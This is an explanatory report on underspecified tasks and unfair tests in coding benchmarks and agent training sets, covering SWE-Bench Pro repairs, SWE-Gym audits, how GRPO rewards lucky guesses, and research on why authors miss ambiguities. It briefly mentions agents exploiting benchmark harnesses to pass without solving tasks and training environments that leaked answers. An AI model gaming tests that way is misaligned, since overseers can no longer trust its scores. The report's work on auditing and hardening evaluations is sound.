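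Three of the other rows match OpenAI's defect types fairly well. Unstated requirements and contradictions affect 156 tasks, compared with the 170 to 180 estimated from OpenAI's figures for strict tests, incomplete prompts and misleading prompts. Weak tests affect 34 tasks, close to the 30 in OpenAI's agent review but half the number its engineers found. Together the three rows make up 26% of the benchmark. The company that built SWE-Bench Pro therefore found nearly as many faults of these types as OpenAI, which had just stopped recommending the benchmark.

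Of the 119 tasks repaired for unstated requirements, only 25 came from flags that engineers had confirmed, and the other 94 came from the final review. Including the 22 discarded tasks, the third round's audits had led to action on 47 of the 141 tasks with this defect, or one third. Most developers might have filled some of the 94 gaps correctly, since the final review could add a detail without a failed attempt. But the additions generally state something that the tests enforce, such as an exact value, message or order. Two audits had missed most of them, although one was done with the statement and tests side by side.

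### A repair rule and a blind test

The engineers' rule was that the statement must describe any behaviour that the reference solution adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the solution produces it. They didn't change tests to fit a statement, and when a test was wrong, they didn't rewrite the statement to match it.

Some tasks cannot be repaired under this rule. If a test checks a detail specific to the original developer's code, the task is unfair unless the statement includes that detail, but including it gives the solution away. Dan and colleagues discarded the 22 tasks of this kind. They also discarded tasks with contradictions that only a new test could resolve, such as one whose interface specifies one type of web-page object while the test supplies another.

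One repaired task comes from Vuls, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses. The solver must make Vuls list the applications installed on a Mac.

1. The hidden test supplies an application stored at /System/Applications/Sample.app whose name fields the program can't read. It expects the name "Sample". The original statement tells the solver to keep names exactly as the system returns them, apart from surrounding spaces, and never mentions removing ".app".
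2. In the failure audit, two of the four configurations used the directory name and reported "Sample.app". The test rejected this, and the auditing model blamed the task.
3. An engineer checked the claim against the task's files. For every such claim, the engineers recorded whether it held fully, partly or not at all, and cited the line that supported their answer.
4. The engineers changed the statement. It now asks for the directory name without its .app extension when the name fields are unreadable, and for empty fields in place of the system's error text. It doesn't explain how the reference solution extracts the name from the file path.
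5. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the new text. Dan and colleagues accepted a repair only if this solution passed the hidden tests.

Step 5 is a blind re-implementation by a second engineer. If step 4 had removed the error text but not addressed the suffix, the reference solution would still have passed, but the second engineer would probably have returned "Sample.app" and failed.

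One successful attempt is still limited evidence that a task is fully specified. Suppose 60% of competent developers would happen to choose the behaviour that the tests accept. A single engineer would then pass, and so miss the gap in the requirements, 60% of the time. Three engineers working independently would all pass only 0.6³ ≈ 22% of the time, but that would triple the cost.

Blind re-implementation can expose a statement with too little detail, but not one with too much. Extra detail makes the second engineer's job easier, so a builder who relied on this check alone would have an incentive to keep adding it. The ban on describing the implementation has to prevent that.

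Dan and colleagues removed some details that gave away the solution. They treated very long requirement sections as a warning sign because these often transcribed the reference solution. One instruction for Tutanota, an encrypted email service, was to update the error handling around a particular decryption call. The revised text describes only which errors the rest of the application should receive.

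Such cases make up a small part of the repair. The engineers corrected 22 tasks for giving the solution away and rejected another 26 flags for this defect, more than they rejected for any other type. The auditing models may have flagged long requirements too readily, or the engineers may have been too tolerant of them. The repair added a previously unstated requirement to 119 statements and removed a spoiler from only 18. Some of the 15 repairs under "Other" added implementation details that fixed no defect.

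### What happened to scores

Dan and colleagues report that a group of 27 tasks whose instructions they repaired included 18 that no configuration tested on the original benchmark had solved. All the leading systems now solve 15. It is unclear from the figure giving these counts whether the 15 are out of the 18 or out of all 27. If they are out of the 18, the repairs made most of those tasks solvable. Even if they are out of the 27, at least 6 are among the 18, because only 9 tasks lie outside that group.

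The repair made a clear difference on the Vuls task. No model passed it before the repair, and all five systems in the comparison passed it afterwards. For the group as a whole, stronger models may account for some of the change, because the failure audit used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, while the later tests also included newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks of V2, failing four. The weakest of the 11 systems tested scored 87.2%. At least one leading system solved each task, which Dan and colleagues take as independent confirmation that every task is solvable. However, the fixes were public before the models were released, so a model could have remembered a detail missing from a task statement. The blind attempts are better evidence that the tasks are solvable, but they covered only the 167 statements that the engineers had edited, not the 475 left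 unchanged.

V2 also has a Hard set of 51 tasks, which Dan and colleagues chose partly because at least two of five model families had failed them. The final review later changed 39 of the 51 statements (76%). At most 128 of the other 591 tasks (22%) have edited statements. Selecting tasks that models fail had again favored tasks with flawed statements, as the difficulty filter for Humanity's Last Exam had. On the repaired versions, the best system solved 98.0% of the Hard tasks and the weakest solved 52.9%, so many remain difficult for weaker models for reasons other than a gap in the text.

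Dan and colleagues also changed how the benchmark runs, to close off exploits that let an agent pass without solving the task.

### A smaller repair checked with models

Pujun Zheng and colleagues published a separate repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in September 2026. They started from 119 tasks that others had reported as faulty, including tasks from OpenAI's audit, and revised 102 of them. (Scale AI also repaired 119 statements, but the matching number is a coincidence.) According to Aggarwal and Hu, Zheng's group revised 75 of the tasks because the tests enforced text, data types, orderings or special cases that the task didn't specify.

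Starting from reports takes less work than auditing all 731 tasks, but it misses defects that nobody has reported. Scale AI found 141 tasks with unstated requirements, nearly twice as many as the group of 75, and it found 94 of the 141 only in a final reading of the whole set. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 201 of the 656 tasks outside the group of 75, which also suggests that many defects remained.

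Dan and colleagues list their refusal to alter a hidden test to match a task statement as another main difference between the two repairs. Loosening an overly strict test removes the solver's need for the missing detail, so repairers don't have to choose between leaving it out of the statement and giving away part of the solution. This could have saved some of the 22 tasks that Scale AI discarded, but it risks letting wrong solutions pass.

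Zheng and colleagues checked their revisions by having models attempt the revised tasks, instead of having engineers attempt them blind. Models can attempt a task many times, which is more likely than one person's attempt to reveal a second reasonable reading. But a model that remembers the original fix can pass even if the revised text still lacks a detail.

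## Audits of training sets for coding agents, 2026

Coding agents train on the same kind of task that SWE-bench uses to test them. SWE-Gym, a widely used training set, has 2,438 tasks collected from GitHub in much the same way as SWE-bench's, and its builders relied on the usual two automatic checks. Unfair tests, which lower a model's score in a benchmark, change how it behaves on later tasks when they are in a training set.

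### From test results to advantages

Under GRPO, training compares a model's attempts at a task with one another. It does this by computing an *advantage* for each attempt, which is its reward r (1 for a pass, 0 for a failure) minus the group's mean reward. Some recipes also divide by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r).

Training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat the others, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If a share p of the group passes, the divided advantage is √((1 − p)/p) for each pass and −√(p/(1 − p)) for each failure. For groups of eight this gives:

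| Attempts that pass | Each pass, undivided | Each failure, undivided | Each pass, divided | Each failure, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.88 | −0.13 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +0.75 | −0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +0.50 | −0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.13 | −0.88 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Training reinforces a passing attempt most strongly when the other seven of eight attempts fail. This is sensible if the pass was a rare success on a hard task, but if the attempt passed by guessing an unstated requirement, training reinforces the guess just as strongly.

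The pandas task described earlier, pandas-53409, is in the row with two passes. With division by the standard deviation, the two attempts that reproduced the project's own sentence get an advantage of +1.73. The other six get −0.58, although they also added the requested warning. Four of these six failed only the test of the warning, but they get the same advantage as the two that failed something else.

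The model attempted this task repeatedly during training. Zhang and colleagues had test-by-test records for 48 attempts, in six groups. Eight attempts earned the reward, and another 15 failed only the test of the warning. When the researchers removed that test's check on the warning's wording, 11 of the 15 passed. With a fair test, 19 attempts would have earned the reward instead of 8.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes the numbers larger but doesn't change which attempts training favours. Zhang and colleagues trained with Dr. GRPO, a variant that originally left out this division. In *Arctic-SWE*, a study of how to train small coding agents, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions. The average score on SWE-bench Verified was 51.9% without the division and 50.2% with it, a difference no larger than the usual spread between two runs of the same recipe.

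### SWE-Gym checked one assertion at a time

Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym in October 2026 with two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They assessed each *assertion* separately, whereas earlier audits had mostly assessed a task's tests as a whole. An assertion is a single check within a test, such as a comparison between an error message and an expected text.

1. Both models read every assertion in the fail-to-pass tests together with the issue, the reference solution and the surrounding code. They did not see how often any model had solved the task. If neither thought that an assertion might reject a correct fix, the task was sound.
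2. For each flagged assertion, each model wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue but differed from the reference solution in the flagged detail. It then ran the hidden tests on this fix.
3. A task counted as faulty if a flagged assertion rejected an alternative fix that the model behind it considered a reasonable reading of the issue.
4. On 374 tasks, mostly because the models disagreed or were unsure, each model also reviewed the other's fix and the two debated. This cleared 171 of the tasks.

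The models judged 2,001 tasks this way and classified 1,091 (55%) as rejecting a correct fix. Both models upheld 963 of these verdicts, and only one upheld the other 128. The share of unfair tasks in all of SWE-Gym may be higher, because the researchers had already dropped tasks with an empty or misleading statement and tasks whose pull request PAIChecker's human annotators had labelled defective.

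About half of the 1,091 tasks test behaviour not requested in the issue. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appear in about a fifth, and some tasks have several of these problems.

The 55% is close to the 61.1% of sampled SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI's reviewers flagged in 2024 for tests that might reject valid solutions. SWE-Gym's builders made their tasks in much the same way as SWE-bench's, but from other projects. Aggarwal and Hu's lower rate of 23% is for SWE-bench Verified, which contains the tasks left after OpenAI's reviewers removed most of those they examined.

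Running an alternative fix proves that the tests are sensitive to the flagged detail, but not that the fix is reasonable. A language model judges that, often the same one that wrote the fix. Two results make the verdicts more credible. The two models' separate fixes failed the same test in 810 of the 1,091 tasks. The alternative fixes were also otherwise sound: 98.3% broke nothing that had worked before, and 92.1% passed every fail-to-pass test that had no flagged assertion.

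Two of the researchers also checked a sample by hand without knowing the audit's verdicts. For each of 45 flagged assertions, they decided whether the issue or the project's code settled what the assertion checks. Both judged that neither did in 33 cases (73%). Among 30 assertions from tasks the audit had kept, one researcher found 3 such gaps and the other found 1.

The people were stricter about tasks that the tested model could sometimes solve. They upheld all 8 flags on never-solved tasks but only 25 of 37 on the others, or 68%. If just 68% of all the verdicts were right, the 55% would fall to

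0.55 × 0.68 ≈ 37%.

This figure may be too low, because a task whose first flagged assertion is fair may have a second that is unfair. The audit seems to have missed few faults. When the models more closely examined 79 randomly chosen tasks that they had cleared, they found 2 with unfair tests.

In one of the 128 disputed verdicts, two models interpreted a bug report differently, and a careful developer could accept either interpretation. A user of MONAI, a Python library for medical images, reported that its ToTensor tool adds an unwanted dimension to zero-dimensional arrays. The user named a numpy function as the cause and gave an example that passes the integer 2 to that function. The hidden test also passes a plain integer to ToTensor. One model interpreted the report as covering only arrays, and so judged that a fix that ignores integers would be correct. The other judged that such a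 fix would leave the problem unsolved, because the user had identified the cause and shown it on an integer.

### One added sentence

Zhang and colleagues tried to repair 588 tasks by adding the missing requirement to the statement, and succeeded with 184. They removed another 471 tasks without attempting a repair, mostly because both models classified them as impossible to fix by rewording. In nearly all the rest, the test required a private name or an internal part of the original fix.

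One repaired task, moto-4846, comes from Moto, a library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that developers can test their programs without using the real ones. The issue said that removing a permission that doesn't exist should raise ResourceNotFoundException, as it does on the real service, but Moto raised no error. The hidden test also required the message "No policy is associated with the given resource.", which the issue didn't give. Qwen3.5-9B, the small model that the researchers later trained, failed all eight attempts. After the researchers added one sentence with the message, it passed seven of eight.

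The pass rate alone would have made this task look very hard, but the comparison showed that the model could already write the fix and only needed eight words missing from the task description.

Across 154 repaired tasks, the model's passes rose by an average of 2.1 out of eight. The average didn't change on 92 unchanged tasks that the researchers measured again, so chance can't explain the rise. Some of the rise may come from hints that the repairs added. In dvc-4005, an issue about metrics and plots in a data-tracking tool, the test calls a function named DvcTree.open directly, so the repair had to name that function. The name also tells the solver where the fix belongs. Passes on that task rose from zero to seven.

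Only 31% of Zhang and colleagues' attempted repairs succeeded, whereas Scale AI's engineers repaired far more tasks with unstated requirements than they discarded. The two groups worked on different tasks and also used different methods. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to write the repairs, and they rejected a repair if either of two other reviews by models included a warning that the text gave the solution away. Each repaired task then had to pass the whole audit again. For part of the set, Claude Opus 5.5 also attempted the repaired tasks blind, and the researchers removed two tasks because the attempts still failed a flagged assertion.

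The resulting set, SWE-Gym-Verified, has 1,087 tasks, 184 of them with a repaired statement. Its name resembles that of SWE-bench Verified, but people checked only a sample of SWE-Gym-Verified. Using the language models cost at least $1.30 per task. Much of that expense may be avoidable, since GPT-6.1 Sol's first reading alone agreed with the final verdict on 95% of tasks, and Claude's on 91%.

### Why a pass-rate filter removes the wrong errors

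Many training recipes drop tasks that the model never solves, on the assumption that these are too hard to teach it anything. Such tasks are also far more likely to have unfair tests. Zhang and colleagues drew an original training sample of 512 SWE-Gym tasks, including 77 that Qwen3.5-9B had never solved in eight attempts and 435 that it had sometimes solved. Of the never-solved tasks, 57 (74%) had tests that reject correct fixes and had not been successfully repaired, compared with 85 (20%) of the others.

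The contrast holds under several changes of method. It is 68% against 13% when only verdicts upheld by both models count, and 61% against 21% by PAIChecker's human labels for the larger pool behind the sample. The contrast sharpened when the researchers gave the model 16 more attempts at the never-solved tasks in that pool, with a larger budget for each. Of the tasks that stayed unsolved, 79% had unfair tests, compared with 34% of those the model solved at least once.

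Dropping the never-solved tasks would take no effort and would remove 57 of the 142 unfair tasks, or 40%, but the model was learning almost nothing from those tasks. When all eight attempts at a task fail, every advantage is zero, and the group contributes nothing to the *gradient*, the direction in which training adjusts the model.

Zhang and colleagues counted the groups in three training runs on the original sample. Of 3,840 groups, 2,365 had a mixture of passes and failures and so carried gradient. The unfair tasks accounted for 482 of these:

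| Unfair tasks | Number of tasks | Groups that carried gradient | Share of all such groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never solved before training | 57 | 21 | 0.9% |
| Sometimes solved before training | 85 | 461 | 19.5% |

The filter would therefore remove 40% of the unfair tasks but only 21 (4%) of the 482 groups in which those tasks influenced the model. The other 96% come from tasks that some attempts pass, often because those attempts happen to match the unstated requirement.

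Even the few groups of attempts from never-solved tasks can train the model toward the wrong behaviour. In moto-5137, the issue asks for one function to return long results in pages. A hidden test requires the same change to a second function that the issue never mentions. The model made 40 attempts in five groups during training, and 30 of the attempts failed only that test. Only one attempt changed the second function, and it was the only one to earn a reward. Training on its group favoured doing more than the issue asked, while the other four groups had no effect.

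Some failures on unfair tasks are correct rejections rather than false negatives. To measure how often the unfair assertions decided the outcome, Zhang and colleagues switched them off and reran the failed attempts. They could do this completely for 20 of the 85 sometimes-solved tasks. On those 20 tasks, 30% of the failed attempts passed when rerun, and 26 of the 49 groups that carried gradient contained at least one such attempt. If the same proportion holds for all 461 groups, about a tenth of the gradient-carrying groups penalised an attempt that had failed only on an unfair assertion. Some of those attempts may still be wrong, because the reduced tests check less.

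*Arctic-SWE* supports the idea that tasks that are never solved have little effect on accuracy when they produce no reward. Liu and colleagues retired a task after three consecutive groups in which every attempt failed. This saved computation but made no clear difference to accuracy, which averaged 53.2% with the rule and 53.9% without it.

### What the audit did for training

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on several sets of 512 tasks to find out whether a cleaner training set produces a better model. The *audited* set came from SWE-Gym-Verified and was about as hard for the untrained model as the original sample, with an average pass rate of 49.8% compared with 48.3%. The *filtered* set was the original sample with its 77 never-solved tasks replaced by sometimes-solved ones. They trained three times on each set, with different random seeds, and tested the resulting models on 397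 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-Bench Pro V2.

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro V2 | Average gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% | |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% | 1.4 points |
| Filtered by pass rate | 61.3% | 51.4% | 0.9 points |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% | 3.9 points |

Training on the audited set gave scores 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro than training on the original set. The filtered set had the highest share of groups with a gradient, at 71%, compared with 66% for the audited set and 62% for the original, but it showed no average benefit. The additional signal evidently didn't help because a fifth of the filtered set's groups with a gradient came from unfair tasks, as in the original set.

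Each set had only three runs. On each benchmark, the weakest audited run scored below the strongest original run, but averaged over the two benchmarks, every audited run gained more than every original run. If the sets were equally good, the audited runs would all rank above the original ones by chance one time in 20. The evidence on the filtered set is weaker still, because leaving out its worst run would raise its average gain from 0.9 points to 2.3, above the original set's.

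Using each run's best checkpoint (a saved version of the model) for the final test probably narrowed the gap. The researchers picked these checkpoints using 100 separate development tasks. Models trained on the original sample did best on those tasks after 20 to 30 steps and then got worse, while those trained on the audited set did best after 60 to 70 steps. At the end of training, at step 80, the development tasks averages were 48.0% for the original sample and 53.0% for the audited set.

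The comparison can't show which part of the audit mattered. The two sets share 314 tasks, and the rest differ because the audit removed some tasks, the researchers replaced them, and a few have new wording. Only 42 of the 512 audited tasks have a repaired statement, so the experiment mostly measures the effect of removal and replacement. It provides very little evidence on whether a repaired task is better for training than a different task that was sound from the start.

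The replacements also changed the mix of tasks. The typical audited task has a longer statement (2,353 characters against 2,040) and one fail-to-pass test instead of two. Some of the audited set's advantage may come from its never-solved tasks, which a model can learn to solve. These tasks made up 6.9% of the groups that had a gradient, compared with 2.6% in the original sample. Zhang and colleagues say they can't separate this benefit from the removal of misleading rewards. They also studied only one 9-billion-parameter model, one training recipe and one source of tasks, so a larger model could respond differently.

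The audit also found that at least 26% of the distinct solutions that passed the audited tasks' tests were wrong. Adding 493 new tests made no detectable difference to scores on the two benchmarks, though the new tests caught about a quarter of these errors in a sample. That result is hard to interpret because the benchmarks' own tests may accept the same kind of wrong solution.

### Seventeen thousand tasks and a smaller judge

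Liu and colleagues cleaned a much larger collection, with 17,861 tasks that had passed the automatic checks. A single model, Qwen3.8-27B, examined each task. It wrote plausible but wrong solutions to see whether the tests would accept them, and correct solutions that differed from the reference to see whether the tests would reject them. The same grader that gives rewards in training scored both kinds.

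The tasks came from three existing sets:

| Source | Tasks judged | Tests too strict | Statement rewritten | Tests too loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 3,515 | 8% | 9% | 28% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 5,308 | 23% | 9% | 22% |
| Scale-SWE | 9,038 | 18% | 5% | 36% |
| All | 17,861 | 18% | 7% | 30% |

Liu and colleagues also removed tasks with other faults, such as a reference solution that didn't fix the issue. This left 7,500 tasks, including 1,233 whose statements they had rewritten.

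The first two columns of percentages both concern missing information, and the judge separated them by a rule much like Scale AI's. In cookiecutter-964, a user complains that a project-creation tool deletes existing files when a *hook* (a small script that runs during the process) fails. Two of the three main tests also require the files to survive a different failure, an undefined variable. Users would want this, so the judge added it to the statement. In walinuxagent-951, a help text omits one option, and the test requires the function that prints the text to return it as well. Adding that requirement to the statement would tell the solver how to build the fix, so the judge rejected the task.

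Strict tests and rewritten statements together affect 25% of the tasks, or 32% in SWE-rebench V2, compared with 55% in SWE-Gym. The tasks differ, but the procedure also tends to produce a lower figure because the judge went through its questions in a fixed order and stopped at the first failure. A task whose tests were both too loose and too strict would therefore appear in only one column. In SWE-Gym, a task got a closer look if either of two stronger models flagged it.

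A language model wrote Scale-SWE's task statements from the tests, much as people wrote SWE-Bench Pro's requirements from its tests. This approach seems to reduce omissions, since Scale-SWE needed the fewest rewrites. But 18% of its tasks still had overly strict tests, and it had the highest share of loose tests. Even if a statement mentions everything the tests check, the tests can accept a solution that ignores the rest of the issue.

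Liu and colleagues trained one model on the 7,500 tasks that the judge accepted and another on 7,500 other tasks. The first model scored higher at all five points where both were tested. The judge had rejected more than nine in ten of the other tasks, so the contrast is sharper than in the SWE-Gym study. The result shows that accepted tasks train a model better than rejected ones, but not how much anyone would gain by cleaning an ordinary set, which contains both kinds. The researchers also ran each side of the comparison only once and did not match the two sets for difficulty.

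A less controlled comparison suggests that the gain from cleaning may be modest. After an earlier training run on unchanged R2E-Gym tasks, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 62.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 38.3% on the original SWE-Bench Pro. After the final run on the cleaned collection, the SWE-bench Verified score was 65.0% and the SWE-Bench Pro score stayed at 38.3%. Liu and colleagues used SWE-bench Verified to choose their checkpoints, which tends to inflate that score. The two runs also differed in the amount of data and several settings.

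Stronger tests seem to have helped more here than in the SWE-Gym study. The researchers took 4,889 tasks with loose tests and trained one model with the old tests and another with stricter ones. The model trained with stricter tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the other never scored above 55.5% in 350 steps. Zhang and colleagues may have seen no effect because they added tests to only 143 of their 512 tasks, whereas every task in this experiment had loose tests.

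### A judge that rates whole tasks

Alibaba's Qwen team describes a simpler filter in *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026). A language model explores each task's files and tests, then judges whether the instruction is clear enough to work from and whether the tests match it. The model doesn't have to produce a rejected fix as evidence.

On tasks that people had labelled, the judge was better at assessing whether the instruction was clear than whether the tests matched it. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was between 91% and 95% for clarity and between 75% and 81% for the match, depending on the set-up. Assessing the match is harder because it requires working out what the tests cover. The faults included instructions that refer to private Slack discussions and tests that expect a spelling mistake from the original code.

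The Qwen team also found far more low-quality tasks among those a model never solved than among those it usually solved. This agrees with the SWE-Gym audit, though the two studies used different tasks, models and definitions of quality.

Filtering by this judge improved an internal Qwen model on SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, and left it about the same on SWE-bench Verified. Zhang and colleagues saw gains on both Verified and Pro, while Liu and colleagues' final run was ahead only on Verified. Some form of cleaning helped in all three studies, but not on the same benchmarks, as one would expect if the true effect is two or three points and runs of the same recipe vary by about as much.

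### Faults that surfaced during training

Other teams found broken tasks only after training had begun. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how General Reasoning, an AI company, trained a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of agents. The training used 147 *environments*, each a collection of tasks with the software that runs and grades them. Some were the company's own and others were public, including SWE-Gym, R2E-Gym and SWE-rebench V2. Zarov and colleagues audited the environments before training and then every one to three days during it.

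The researchers made 305 fixes in the code of 114 environments. R2E-Gym contained tasks with empty statements, the extreme case of an underspecified task. In TMax-15K, another public set, 982 tasks lacked reference programs they needed. In 34 environments, the researchers repaired or dropped tasks with faults such as wrong reference answers, swapped inputs to the grader, or tests that no solution could pass.

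The auditors list incomplete task specifications among the problems that affected nearly all the public environments, but give no count of such tasks. They checked the best-scoring attempts in each environment for signs of cheating and found 60 environments that revealed some form of the answer. This method was better at finding leaked answers than underspecified tasks, because an agent that fails when the task description omits a requirement gets an ordinary low score, which attracts less attention than a suspiciously high one.

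Zarov and colleagues warn about failures caused by the environment rather than the agent. Training treats the resulting false zeros as real results. Because these zeros often follow particular kinds of behaviour, they bias what the model learns as well as adding noise. The pandas task is a small example, since all its false zeros went to attempts that worded the warning in their own way.

### Incomplete problems in a mathematics set

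Training sets for mathematics have similar gaps, though apparently fewer. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to audit 38,272 problems from OpenMathReasoning, a public collection, before training on them. They removed 4,471 problems (11.7%), including 987 (2.6% of the whole set) in which the question or the reference answer was incomplete.

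The 987 problems cover two kinds of defect, so fewer than 987 were incomplete. Some problems were underspecified in other ways, such as needing a figure that was missing. Even if every removed problem had been underspecified, their share would be about a fifth of the 55% in SWE-Gym.

Part of the difference comes from the grading. A mathematics problem usually asks for one value, which the grader checks. A coding task's tests can also check names, messages and the order of results, any of which the issue may not have mentioned. The audits also used different methods. Zhang and colleagues tested each problem with an alternative correct answer. Li and colleagues did not do this, and looked instead for problems that would confuse an automatic grader.

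## Why authors and reviewers fail to notice missing requirements

Software projects suffered from missing requirements long before coding benchmarks existed. A customer describes what a program should do, a developer builds it, and they discover only when it runs that they had different things in mind. *Requirements engineering*, the field that studies such descriptions, has a leading explanation for why careful readers miss these gaps. The explanation fits a few of the audited sets well but hardly applies to others.

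### Settling on one meaning

A reader of an ambiguous sentence usually thinks of one meaning that makes sense and moves on without noticing the others. This is *unconscious disambiguation*. Berry (2007), in the lecture slides *Requirements Engineering*, calls it "subconscious disambiguation" and takes the term from Donald Gause, a writer on software requirements.

*Detecting Ambiguities in Requirements Documents Using Inspections* (Kamsties, Berry and Paech, 2001) describes a requirement that a water tank's pumps shut off if the water stays above 100 metres for more than four seconds. Because the water level fluctuates, the rule could refer to the mean level over those four seconds, the median, the minimum, or the root mean square (an average that gives extra weight to high values). The software engineers assumed the minimum and never noticed the alternatives, although engineers in many other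 fields would have assumed the root mean square. If the rule uses the minimum, large, rapid waves that keep dipping below 100 metres could keep the pumps running while the tank becomes dangerously full.

The grammar of a rule doesn't show that a requirement is missing. Kamsties and colleagues report that, in one requirements document, 4 ambiguities came from the language itself and 54 depended on knowledge of the project or its field. For example, an instruction to generate a dial tone is clear for a telephone system in one country but ambiguous for a system used in several, because national standards differ. The law questions in MMLU that depend on American rules without mentioning them have the same flaw.

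Kamsties and colleagues expect little from a checklist on which readers simply answer whether a requirement is ambiguous, because a reader who sees only one meaning will say no. OpenAI's reviewers in 2024 had a far more detailed rubric, but they still had to judge whether the issue was clear.

Kamsties and colleagues consider the most effective method to be one from *Exploring Requirements*, a 1989 book by Donald Gause and Gerald Weinberg. Several people each explain what the text means to them, and someone compares the explanations. An ambiguity then shows up as a disagreement, even if no reader noticed it. Natural Questions contains an accidental version of this procedure, since five annotators answered each test query separately. Their answers matched in fewer than half of the comparisons. The method takes a lot of work, so Kamsties and colleagues consider it practical only for small sets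 of requirements.

### How many ambiguities inspectors find

Kamsties and colleagues ran controlled experiments with students at two German universities. Three reviewers, spending 4.5 hours in total, found 18% of the ambiguities in a document when they used a general inspection method, and 25% when they used a method tailored to the type of system. Students who turned the document into a formal model noticed only 9%. These percentages depend on a count of all the ambiguities in the document, which may be too low. If so, the true percentages are even lower.

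The 9% helps to explain how blind re-implementation works. Writing a program from a task statement is much like writing a formal model. Every gap forces a choice, and the writer makes most of these choices without noticing. A blind solver will therefore seldom report that a statement is ambiguous, but the check still works because the hidden tests compare the solver's choices with the author's.

Blind solving misses an ambiguity whenever the solver and the author choose the same interpretation, which happens often. In the modelling experiment, the students interpreted 72% of the ambiguities correctly. If that rate applied to ambiguous tasks, a single blind solver would expose only 28% of them. Additional solvers would expose more, but not the ambiguities that almost everyone reads as intended.

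Kamsties and colleagues conclude from the 72% that nobody needs to find every ambiguity. Other research on software projects supports this view. In *The Prevalence and Impact of Persistent Ambiguity in Software Requirements Specification Documents*, Ribeiro acknowledges recent studies in which repeated inspections and discussions seemed to resolve ambiguity. But Ribeiro is concerned with *persistent ambiguity*, the kinds that survive repeated inspections because people disambiguate them without noticing. In *The prevalence and severity of persistent ambiguity in software requirements specifications*, Ribeiro and Berry (2020) add that researchers who study detection methods assume the search is worth the effort, an assumption that two earlier groups had tried to test.

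Software projects can tolerate ambiguous requirements largely because an unsure developer can ask the customer, and a customer who dislikes the result can ask for a change. The solver of a benchmark task usually has no one to ask, and a reasonable misreading fails the hidden tests.

### Tapped songs and ambiguous sentences

Readers may disambiguate a task unconsciously, and its author has the further handicap of knowing what the text should mean. Two psychological experiments measured how far such knowledge distorts people's judgement of their own clarity. The first resembles a task with an unstated requirement, and the second a task with an ambiguous statement.

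For a 1990 doctoral dissertation at Stanford, Elizabeth Newton asked people to tap the rhythm of well-known songs for listeners, who had to name the songs. The tappers expected the listeners to recognise about half of them, but the listeners recognised 3 of 120, or 2.5%. The listeners heard only the taps, without the melody that the tappers were hearing in their heads.

Whoever wrote the club's task already had "oldest first" in mind and is in a similar position. The missing information was never in the message, so rereading the message more carefully will not show that anything is missing.

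Newton's result shows that authors are likely to overestimate how well solvers will understand their tasks, but the size of the tappers' error can't be used to estimate how often authors miss a gap. Tapping removes the melody and words from every song, and the tapper can't put them back. A task statement usually conveys most of what the solver needs, and an author who discovers a gap can add a sentence.

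Keysar and Henly's *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002) tested whether speakers can tell if listeners have understood an ambiguous sentence. According to the Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, the speaker in each of 40 pairs read out 16 such sentences, trying to convey an assigned meaning for each. One was "Angela killed the man with the gun", in which either Angela or the man could have had the gun. After each sentence, the speaker turned away and judged whether the listener had understood. Speakers thought listeners had understood 72% of the time, but listeners understood only 61% of the time.

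The 11-point gap hides two kinds of error that partly cancel out. According to Read the Sequences' *Illusion of Transparency*, speakers thought they had succeeded in 46% of the cases where the listener had misunderstood, and thought they had failed in 12% of the cases where the listener had understood. These figures fit the total:

0.39 × 0.46 + 0.61 × 0.88 ≈ 0.72.

The speakers therefore overlooked nearly half of their failures. If task authors did equally well, rereading their own tasks would be worthwhile but would still leave many ambiguities in place.

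Authors may do worse than the speakers, who knew that every sentence was ambiguous. Keysar told the Chicago Maroon that people are less alert to ambiguity in everyday conversation. But authors choose their own words and may avoid some of the problems in these sentences, which Keysar and Henly chose for their ambiguity.

Schonwlad reports in *Researchers show people overestimate ability to effectively communicate ambiguous information* that speakers overestimated how well they communicated more often when the grammar was ambiguous than when a single word was. A pause or a stress can help clarify grammar but not an ambiguous word such as "letter", and the speakers seem to have trusted their intonation too much. A written task has no intonation, so this source of overconfidence may matter less for authors.

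A larger experiment suggests that the people receiving a message are overconfident too. *The Extreme Illusion of Understanding* (2022) tested 120 pairs of Mandarin speakers. One person in each pair said phrases with four possible meanings each, such as "What have you been up to?", and the other tried to pick the intended meaning. Listeners picked the right meaning 44% of the time, but speakers believed they had done so 70% of the time, and listeners themselves believed 85%. The listeners' confidence was only weakly related to their accuracy, with an average correlation of 0.17.

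The listeners' result suggests that a reviewer who sees only a task statement and misreads it will usually feel sure of the wrong meaning, and so will have nothing to report. The researchers consider their findings directly applicable to messages that allow no reply, such as emails and notes, and are less certain that they apply to conversation. A task statement also allows no reply. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* presents evidence of a similar bias when people write to language models, which usually solve benchmark tasks.

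### Reviewers who have seen the answer

In 2024, OpenAI's reviewers opened each pull request before they judged the issue. If authors overlook missing requirements because they already know the answer, reviewers who have seen the solution should overlook them too, but the experiments have produced conflicting results on whether they do.

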